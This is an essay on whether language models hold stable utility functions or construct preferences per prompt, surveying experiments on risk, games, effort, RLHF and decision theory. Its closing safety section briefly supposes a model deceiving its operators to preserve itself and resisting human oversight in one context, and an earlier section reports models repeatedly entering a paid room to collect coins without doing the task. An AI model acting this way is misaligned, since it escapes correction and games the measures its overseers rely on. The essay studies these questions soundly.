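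Gemma probably combines stored information about the tasks with the prompt's description of the character, rather than storing a separate ranking for each persona and using the prompt to select one. Separate rankings might explain the preferences of a stock villain, but they are less plausible for a character with a particular ten-sentence biography, whose preferences change when one sentence does. The moderate version of the constructed-preference view describes something similar in people, who store the ingredients of a preference but trade them off differently depending on the occasion.

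The default assistant could still have a stored ranking of tasks, meaning that its weights produce the same evaluation for many different questions. To test this, researchers could ask the model to choose between tasks, rate them and put a price on them, and read the probe each time. A stored ranking should produce the same order throughout. The steering results can't replace this test, because strong steering could raise a task's rating and its chance of being chosen even if the model normally evaluated the task differently for each question. The study also covered only tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same direction ranks human lives against money.

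### One number for attitudes to risk

A stored trade-off should also show up in behaviour, as a single set of parameters that explains many choices. Buchanan and Foster tested this for risk. They asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described only by an average return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much returns vary. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

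$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Each open model faced 680 pairs of portfolios, in both orders.

Every model was averse to risk, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011. These differences can change which portfolio a model prefers. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With GPT-4o's estimated $\beta$ of 0.007, the safer portfolio has a value of 4.2 and the riskier one 2.4, so the model would prefer the safer one. With GPT-4o mini's estimated $\beta$ of 0.004, the values are 5.0 and 6.5, so it would prefer the riskier one.

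For the open models, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps between the two options' scores, after correcting for position. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, and it supports something like a stable attitude to risk within this task. But all the main comparisons used the same template, so they can't show whether the same $\beta$ would apply to insurance or medical decisions. Buchanan and Foster point out that people's attitudes to risk also differ between domains.

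The models did worst when the options included a clearly inferior third portfolio. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama model, on an index where 1 means the third portfolio had no effect on the comparison between the other two.

This index makes decisive models look less stable because it measures changes in the odds. The same change in value moves Gemma's scores nearly 40 times as much as Llama's. By a rough conversion of the averages, the third portfolio had the same effect on Gemma's comparison as a change of 1.8 percentage points in return, and the same effect on Llama's as a change of about 4 points. Llama's valuations may therefore have been less stable than Gemma's, even though Llama scored much better on the index. If each portfolio had a fixed value, the third portfolio would not have shifted either model's comparison.

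### One set of priorities for several games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether the same parameters work across different tasks. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three two-player games. In one, players contribute to a public good; in another, they pay to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. The games last up to five rounds, and the model's partner follows a rule stated in the prompt.

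The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome by

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\right\}$$

where $X$ is the model's earnings, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ say how much money, equality and the environment matter. The altruism parameter $\theta_a$ divides the concern for money between the two players, from 0 (only its own earnings count) to 1 (only the partner's do).

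A player with given priorities can still choose badly, so the full model has five more parameters, which account for choosing randomly, choosing imprecisely, repeating the last move, neglecting later rounds, and giving later rounds less weight. Abels and colleagues estimated these together with the priorities so that a failure to plan ahead wouldn't automatically count as selfishness.

They also estimated the priorities from 15 choice tests, such as dividing money with someone else. The researchers designed five of the tests, and the other ten were already established. Without a persona, the models seemed much more generous in these tests than in the games. Their estimated altruism was about 0.5 in the tests, which means equal concern for both players' money, but close to 0 in all three games. Concern for the environment was also lower in the games.

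This difference can change whether a model should contribute to the public good. Suppose each token contributed costs the model a net 0.6 tokens and gives its partner 0.8. If only money counts, a player with an altruism of 0.5 gains from contributing, because $0.5 \times (-0.6) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.1$. A player with an altruism of 0 loses 0.6 and should contribute nothing. In the final round of the games, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

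If the utility function describes the choices correctly, one stored set of priorities can't explain both sets of estimates. But the function may leave out a relevant difference between the two situations. A model could reasonably care less about a partner who follows a fixed rule than about the recipient of a gift. Estimated altruism was low in three different games, which is some evidence of a stable tendency, though the tendency might be to play to win whenever a prompt describes a game.

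Abels and colleagues then gave the models personas with 23 different sets of priorities. Parameters estimated from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model played perfectly according to its persona. For environmental and material concerns, estimates from different games also agreed more closely with each other than with the test results.

These successes are weak evidence of preferences stored in the model's weights, because the prompt for every game included the persona's instructions. A model that took its priorities from those instructions each time would also behave similarly across games. Even with the instructions, results varied for the persona that cared only about the environment. Its estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.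 Predicting choices across games without a persona would be a better test of a stored utility function.

### Do models keep their preferences when they have a cost?

If a model says it likes something, it should be willing to give something up for it. Tagliabue and Dung tested this with Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while 3.7 Sonnet more often named AI and creativity.

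Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some sessions, after the model had read four letters, entering the favourite room began to cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room 2, from a budget of 200. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table gives the average share of letters that came from the favourite room, which would be 25% if the model had no preference:

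| Model | Free entry | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When rooms were free to enter, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read what they said they liked. Stating a preference and choosing what to read are quite different, so this match is better evidence of a stable tendency than agreement between answers to two similar questions. But the match might arise simply because a model that tends to write about consciousness when given a free choice also tends to continue any text in that direction, including a list of rooms to visit.

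The fees and rewards were meant to show how strong the preferences were. Opus 4 still read the most letters in its favourite room under both conditions, though with rewards the margin over the criticism room was small, 3.6 letters to 3.3. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when entry was free, but with rewards it read an average of 4.6 letters in the criticism room and 2.5 in its favourite.

These results are hard to interpret as a trade-off because the coins had no stated use. A model could treat them as worthless or as the score of a game. Opus 4 had spent at most 72 of its 200 coins by the end of any session with fees and a recorded balance, so the fees hardly limited it. Some models also found that they could earn coins by entering the best-paid room repeatedly without reading anything. Sonnet 4's change of behaviour could reflect a stored ranking that puts coins above conversation,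 or a new goal that it picked up from the prompt.

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave these models and one open model a questionnaire about wellbeing. The answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers changed incidental features of the prompt, for example by asking for a flower emoji after every word. The agreement between what the models said and what they did in the rooms therefore didn't extend to everything they reported about themselves.

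### Do preferred outcomes make models try harder?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for something they want, as people often do. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or adopting a policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs.

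They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes.

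| What one version had | How often it beat the other |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% came from 8,400 pairs, before ties were removed, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is possible, but none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable one. The direct appeal worked in 25 of the 28, so the models could produce work the judges preferred. The appeal also made the texts longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so some of its effect may not reflect better writing.

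The fitted utilities are therefore a poor guide to what makes these models try harder. That doesn't rule out a stored ranking, since a ranking can guide choices without affecting effort. A conscientious translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still work equally well for both. Assistants may do the same, because developers train them to do good work on whatever the user asks.

The contrast between outcomes may also have been too weak. In three of the four sets, even a low-ranked outcome meant saving lives, so a model that valued all the lives had a reason to do well each time. Work for the harmful outcomes did lose more often than it won. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had likely trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm, which need not come from a ranking of outcomes.

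In an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026), models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. A utility function may summarise what a model will recommend or refuse without describing anything the model pursues. For someone worried about hidden goals, whether the function describes something the model pursues matters more than whether it predicts 90% or 95% of choices.

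### Where a stored ranking could come from

Post-training is an obvious source of any stable preferences a model has. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict the raters' judgements. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it works as a utility function over responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things that a rater's judgement may reflect. The rater may have a genuine preference, which should stay the same when the wording changes or time passes. The rater may also construct a preference from whatever stands out in the two responses, or answer without having any preference. Survey researchers have long studied this last case. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered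 the same political question months apart gave close to random answers.

Judgements can also be stable and still measure the wrong thing. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be consistent. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values when they had answered different questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings leaned in particular directions, so it didn't average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These raters may hold different opinions from the rest, so removing them can change the mix of views as well as the amount of noise. The researchers accept that many comparisons are sound, especially where one response is clearly better.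 They expect the most trouble with ambiguous questions about values, where a model's preferences matter most.

A model trained on constructed judgements need not construct its own preferences. The reward model's scores cannot form cycles, even if the raters' choices did. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning gave a model an orderly attitude to risk, and it would have worked even if no one had ever held that attitude. Training could similarly turn a rater's passing judgement into a lasting tendency in the model.

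However, RLHF rewards good responses to particular prompts, and a good villain's monologue differs from good medical advice. Pretraining likewise exposes a model to authors and characters who want different things. Both stages encourage a model to learn how to evaluate options from many points of view, as Gemma did for Damien Kross, but neither requires it to have a fixed dollar value for a life before someone asks.

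## Whether an underlying utility function is an unnecessary or confused idea

A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model has no fixed dollar value for a life. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a utility function describes when it fits a person's choices, and their two main answers also apply to models.

On the *as-if* reading, a utility function only summarises a person's choices. The person chooses as if they were maximising it, whatever goes on in their head. On the *realist* reading, the function describes a state of the person that causes the choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend realism and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically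 favour the realist reading and economists the as-if one. He argues that realism is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the as-if reading to say how they should choose.

### What a representation theorem proves

The as-if reading relies on representation theorems. According to such a theorem, a certain type of function fits a person's choices if and only if the choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. The proof doesn't depend on how the person makes the choices.

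Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, mentions people who choose by going down a checklist. Suppose a flat-hunter rejects flats without a balcony, then those far from a station, then those without parking, skipping any step that would leave no flats. If we give each flat 4 points for a balcony, 2 for a nearby station and 1 for parking, the flat that survives the checklist always has the highest total. The flat-hunter has a utility function in the as-if sense, but never adds up points or decides how much a balcony is worth.

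Critics of the idea of an underlying utility function make at least three objections, which have different force against the two readings:

| Objection | Against the as-if reading | Against the realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| The function doesn't exist | Right only if the choices break the axioms | Right if no internal state does this job, however orderly the choices are |
| It explains nothing beyond the choices | Largely right, though the function may predict new choices | Wrong if researchers can find the state and show that it causes choices |
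| The phrase has no clear meaning | Wrong once we fix the options and the situations | Right until someone specifies what would count as such a state |

One reply to the first objection is that anyone without a utility function would lose money to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them poorer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the counterexample of a person who never trades anything. This person keeps tea when they have tea and coffee when they have coffee, so no fixed ranking of drinks explains their behaviour, but a money pump can't work on them because they refuse every trade.

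Realists have the most trouble with the second objection. Some of them define a preference by its role, as whatever state leads from a person's situation to their choice. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that, on this definition, claims about preferences are only claims about which situations produce which choices. To claim more, realists need some other way to detect the state. Researchers who study models can do this more easily than economists, because they can read and alter a model's activations.

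### Testing for a utility function without specifying one

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test language models. The tester checks whether some objective fits all of a model's answers, and doesn't need to know what the model ought to prefer.

In one of his tests, a model divides a budget between goods at various prices. Suppose bread costs 1 dollar and cheese 2 dollars, and the model spends 10 dollars on 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. The prices then swap, and it spends 10 dollars on 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8 dollars and spent the remaining 2 on more food, so no utility function that assigns higher utility to more of each good can fit both choices. These choices would score 0.8 on a standard index, because the contradiction disappears if we count only baskets that cost less than 80% of the budget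 as affordable.

Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of a possible 1 on four kinds of budget problem, better than people did in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and harder tests might expose more contradictions.

Andrews stresses that even a model that passes every test might have a terrible objective. Many different utility functions can fit the same answers. He also suggests using the scores as penalties in training. A model trained until the penalties reached zero would choose as if it had a utility function, but that would not show that it had one before training.

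Andrews advises testers to keep the model in one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. But he counts conflicting answers to two paraphrases of a problem as a violation. The theorems don't distinguish a new role from new wording, so testers have to decide for themselves how to classify a prompt like "You are writing a reddit post", which could be either.

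### Fitting costs to medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, went further and estimated a particular function. They gave four models descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or a problem behind an infant's crying. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. The expected costs of the three actions are

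$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and deferring 0.5, a model that minimises expected cost will rule the condition out at a probability of 10%, defer at 30% and diagnose at 60%.

The researchers needed the probabilities because a choice alone doesn't separate a model's beliefs from its utilities. A model may diagnose a disease because it thinks the disease is likely or because it thinks missing a case would be disastrous. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the more general point that different numbers for a person's beliefs can produce the same preferences if the rule for combining them with utilities also changes.

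Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best fitted each model's decisions, allowing for noise. They then counted how often the model took the action with the lowest expected cost:

| Model | Using costs the model reported | Using fitted costs | Using costs refitted with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
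| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own reports did, though only slightly for Llama. Some of the matches were easy to get, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a function that assigns almost no cost to deferring will predict that.

The prompts in the last column gave each model a probability it had already estimated, yet the models became more decisive and the implied disutility of deferring rose. A model's decisions can thus be orderly under two different prompts and still imply a different disutility under each.

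The researchers also tested whether the fitted costs could predict the effect of a new prompt. The predicted improvement in the decisions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56 when they told the models which costs to use, but at −0.26 when they supplied the true probability instead. The prediction assumed that supplying a better probability would change only the model's belief, but its costs changed too. Re-estimating the costs after the new prompts raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but those estimates came from the same decisions whose improvement they were meant to predict.

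Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it. On this as-if reading, the utility function can be useful without being "underlying", but its usefulness depends on how well it predicts behaviour. Here it predicted the response to one kind of prompt but not the other.

### The inner rational agent

Economists face a similar problem when they use choices to judge what is good for people. Cafeteria customers may take more cake if it is at the front of the counter. Many economists treat such effects as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it assumes an *inner rational agent* with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

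They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its reasoning should produce a complete ranking. Rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Inconsistent choices also don't reveal the inner agent's preferences. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

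Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. If those facts don't settle which is better, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. If rationality required a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along.

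Infante and colleagues find a real example in the statistician Leonard Savage, whose choices broke the axioms he had proposed. He preferred 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of 500,000. Expected utility theory permits either preference but not both. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, decided that he should prefer the 11% chance of 500,000, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict, so although reflection made Savage's preferences consistent, it didn't show that he had held those preferences all along.

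Some mistakes are clear. Infante and colleagues accept that households want to pay less for the same energy, even if a complicated tariff leads them to pay more. When a model picks the worse of two versions of the same outcome, as happened in under 3% of Ajayi and colleagues' direct comparisons, we can reasonably call it a slip. The outbreak problem is less clear, like the coffee mug. GPT-4.1's answers to the two wordings conflict, but this doesn't show whether it should choose the safe program or the gamble.

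Putting a dollar value on a life is more like choosing between cake and fruit, because a model could reason perfectly and still have nothing that determines the answer. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's valuations varied more across contexts when it reasoned than when it didn't. We would not expect this if reasoning freed an inner agent from its shell.

Infante and colleagues don't object to adjusting inconsistent data to fit a theory, which they call *regularisation*, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted. By this standard, Mazeika and colleagues could average a model's choices over both orders of the options to get a usable summary, but they would need more evidence than a good fit to say that they had removed a bias and revealed the model's true values. Expected utility theory will roughly fit the choices even of people who never think in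 those terms, because almost any sensible way of choosing favours larger prizes and better odds.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they criticise, replies by questioning their claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. Researchers can investigate this question directly in models by looking for an evaluation that stays the same when irrelevant features of the prompt change.

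### Respecting choices without looking beneath them

The strongest defence of using inconsistent choices as a guide to welfare is Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), which defines welfare by the choices themselves and doesn't claim to recover true preferences. In their framework, a person *unambiguously chooses* $x$ over $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Someone deciding for the person should follow these comparisons and accept that the rest are unsettled.

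Bernheim and Rangel would discard some choices, but only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses $x$ after hearing both options described, but chooses $y$ when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should follow the choice of $x$. The person was mistaken about the options, so we can identify the mistake without knowing their hidden preferences.

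This approach works fairly well for models. Researchers could ask GPT-4.1 how many people die under the program that saves 200 of 600, and discard its choice if it gets the number wrong. But they would have grounds to discard the choices Claude made while writing a school essay only if they found that Claude had misread the outcomes. Otherwise, they would have to keep both those choices and the conflicting ones Claude made in other contexts.

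"Never" is too strict for a program that samples its answers, because even an answer with a probability of 1% will turn up eventually. Researchers could instead say that a model unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if its chance of choosing $y$ is always below 5% when $x$ is available.

They would also need to offer more than two options at a time. Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous choices can't form a cycle, but their proof requires data on choices from every finite set of options, not just pairs. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, it has to pick one. If it picks A, it has chosen A with C available, so it doesn't unambiguously choose C over A, and the cycle is broken. With the 5% rule, the same reasoning excludes cycles of up to 20 outcomes, because each outcome in such a cycle would have less than a 5% chance of being picked from the full set,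 and the chances have to add up to 100%.

### Describing the options more finely

A defender of the utility function can say that a model choosing for a Reddit post and a model choosing for a news article face different options, so different choices aren't inconsistent. Infante and colleagues attribute a similar argument to the economist Michael Bacharach. If Joe sees his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", he has no reason to choose the same food after someone swaps their positions. Bacharach argues that decision theory doesn't specify which things count as the same.

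This rescue is too permissive, because any set of choices is consistent if we describe the options finely enough. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a situation becomes part of the option, each option is available in only one situation, and a choice in one gives no guidance about choices in another. Trhlik and colleagues' 50 outcomes in five contexts would become 250 options, which form 31,125 pairs. They compared only the 6,125 pairs whose members share a context, so we could add 100 to the utility of everything in the Reddit context without changing any prediction about those pairs.

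Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what belongs in the description of an option by imagining someone else taking over the decision. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the option, but an arbitrary number that the chooser saw beforehand is a feature of the act of choosing. They accept that people may draw this line differently in less obvious cases.

By this test, when a model picks a country to praise in a vlog, the vlog could be part of the option, because an editor who took over would still be picking a country for a vlog. But a saved life and a million dollars are the same outcomes whatever the model is writing. The finer description is therefore a reasonable defence of the shifts in choices between countries, but a much weaker defence of the shifts in choices between outcomes.

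### A separate function for each context

Another rescue keeps the outcomes as they are and gives the model a different utility function in each context. Suppose that a model would rather prevent an AI from copying itself (A) than prevent one death (B) when it writes an essay, but has the opposite preference when it writes a Reddit post. These utilities fit both choices perfectly:

| | Essay | Reddit post |
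|---|---|---|
| A: prevent the copying | 1 | 0 |
| B: prevent the death | 0 | 1 |

If the model had chosen B in the essay and A in the Reddit post, we could have swapped the columns and still fit both choices perfectly. No pair of choices could have been evidence against this function. It also predicts nothing about a news article, because it has no column for one.

To make a prediction, we have to specify how context affects the utilities. Suppose that researchers ask people to rate how formal each context is, from 0 to 1, before they see any of the model's choices. They then assume that

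$$u(A,c) - u(B,c) = a + b\,f(c)$$

where $f(c)$ is the formality of context $c$. If the essay has a formality of 1 and the Reddit post 0, and the differences in utility are 1 and −1 as in the table, then $a = -1$ and $b = 2$. For a news article with a formality of 0.8 the difference is 0.6, and for a vlog with a formality of 0.2 it is −0.6. The model should therefore choose A in the news article and B in the vlog, and if it doesn't, the function is wrong.

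With four contexts, a model can choose between A and B in 16 different patterns. Separate utility functions for each context can fit all 16, but the formality rule fits only the 8 in which the choice changes at most once as formality increases. With ten contexts, the rule fits only 20 of 1,024 patterns, so it would be impressive if a model's choices fit the rule.

The same standard applies to personas. Fitting one utility function to the default assistant and another to the Damien Kross persona shows only that each is fairly consistent. Gilg and colleagues' probe showed more, because its scores shifted appropriately when one sentence of a biography changed. Bernheim and Rangel similarly warn about keeping only the situations in which a person's choices agree, since all behaviour is coherent within a narrow enough scope.

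### A coarse order with constructed trade-offs

The evidence from models fits a middle position better than either extreme. A model may store a coarse order, in which a cure for Alzheimer's disease is better than a nuclear war, and construct finer trade-offs when a prompt calls for them. Bernheim and Rangel analyse a similar case, a person whose choices are consistent under any one anchor but change with the anchor. A simplified version for lives and money is

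$$U = L + dM$$

where $L$ is the number of lives saved, $M$ is the amount of money in millions of dollars, and $d$ is the weight that the context gives to money. Suppose that $d$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. The model will always prefer saving 3 lives to saving 1 life and receiving 3 million dollars, because that money is never worth more than 1.5 lives. If the offer rises to 1 life and 5 million dollars, the money is worth between 1 and 2.5 lives, so the choice depends on the context.

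Researchers can test this by estimating the range of $d$ from some choices and predicting which other choices should never change. A context that raises the weight of money in one comparison should also raise it in the others. If every comparison needed its own range, the position would be no better than positing a separate function for each context.

On this view, the unsettled trade-offs need not be a defect. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people may have nothing to maximise. He thought people have many goals with no common measure, so a complete preference ordering may be impossible.

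The middle position also has difficulties. A coarse order is only weak evidence of stored values, since a model that responded only to how pleasant a description sounds would also rank nuclear war near the bottom. The order may also depend on the method used to measure it. It held up across Trhlik and colleagues' contexts, where the model always chose between two options, but Hung's forced choices and points games produced almost unrelated rankings of outcomes about the model itself.

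Unambiguous choices may not form an order in the usual sense, because a model could unambiguously choose A over B and B over C while its choice between A and C varied. Researchers would also have to say in advance which comparisons they expect to stay the same. Otherwise, they could wait for the results and then call whatever stayed the same "stored" and whatever changed "constructed".

### Claims about safety

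Someone who treats a fitted function as a summary of a model's choices can make claims about situations like the ones tested. If a hospital wants to know how a model weighs missed cases against false alarms, Yamin and colleagues' method is a better guide than the model's own account. But the hospital should fit the weights under the prompt it will use, since just adding a probability to the prompt can change them.

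Other warnings require realism. An argument that a model values its own survival, and would therefore deceive its operators in an untested situation, assumes that whatever produced the model's answers about shutdown will also operate when it has a chance to deceive. To support that assumption, we would need interventions inside the model or predictions that succeed across very different tasks. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't write better when a preferred outcome was at stake, so we can't assume that a preference expressed in one task will affect another.

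A model without a utility function or a settled ranking of its options can still do harm when a prompt contains the wrong cues, and its behaviour may be harder to predict than that of a model with a known objective.

On the middle position, safety testers should report the whole range of a model's trade-offs and pay most attention to the worst ones. If a model accepts human oversight in four contexts and resists it in a fifth, an average would hide the resistance, which is the most important result.

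### Claims about welfare

Bernheim illustrates a further problem for welfare claims with a person who divides a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. The person might be happier if someone else gave them the whole prize. We can't learn this from their choices, because they would feel responsible for any unequal division they chose, even if they chose to let someone else impose it. If well-being can depend on the situation in which a choice is made, even perfectly consistent choices aren't enough to show which situation is better for the person.

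If a model consistently chooses friendly conversations over abusive ones, that doesn't show that abuse is bad for it. A realist who found the internal state that causes those choices would still need a reason to think the state involves well-being. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem for people by defining welfare in terms of choice. That works only if we already have reason to respect the chooser's decisions, and whether we do is part of the dispute about models.

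### Architects, not archaeologists

In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic advise designers of environmental surveys to work as architects, not archaeologists. They describe such a survey as a kind of tutorial that builds a dollar value while eliciting it.

The developers of a medical model could follow this advice by deciding how it should weigh missed cases against false alarms, defending that decision publicly, and testing whether the model acts on it. Instructing the model may not be enough. When Yamin and colleagues specified the costs in the prompt, GPT-5's implied cost ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

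For safety, it doesn't matter whether a model already had a trade-off or developers trained it in, as long as it holds up in use. The origin does matter for welfare, because if developers train a model to prefer continuing its work, its later choice to continue shows that the training succeeded but gives little evidence that the work is good for it.
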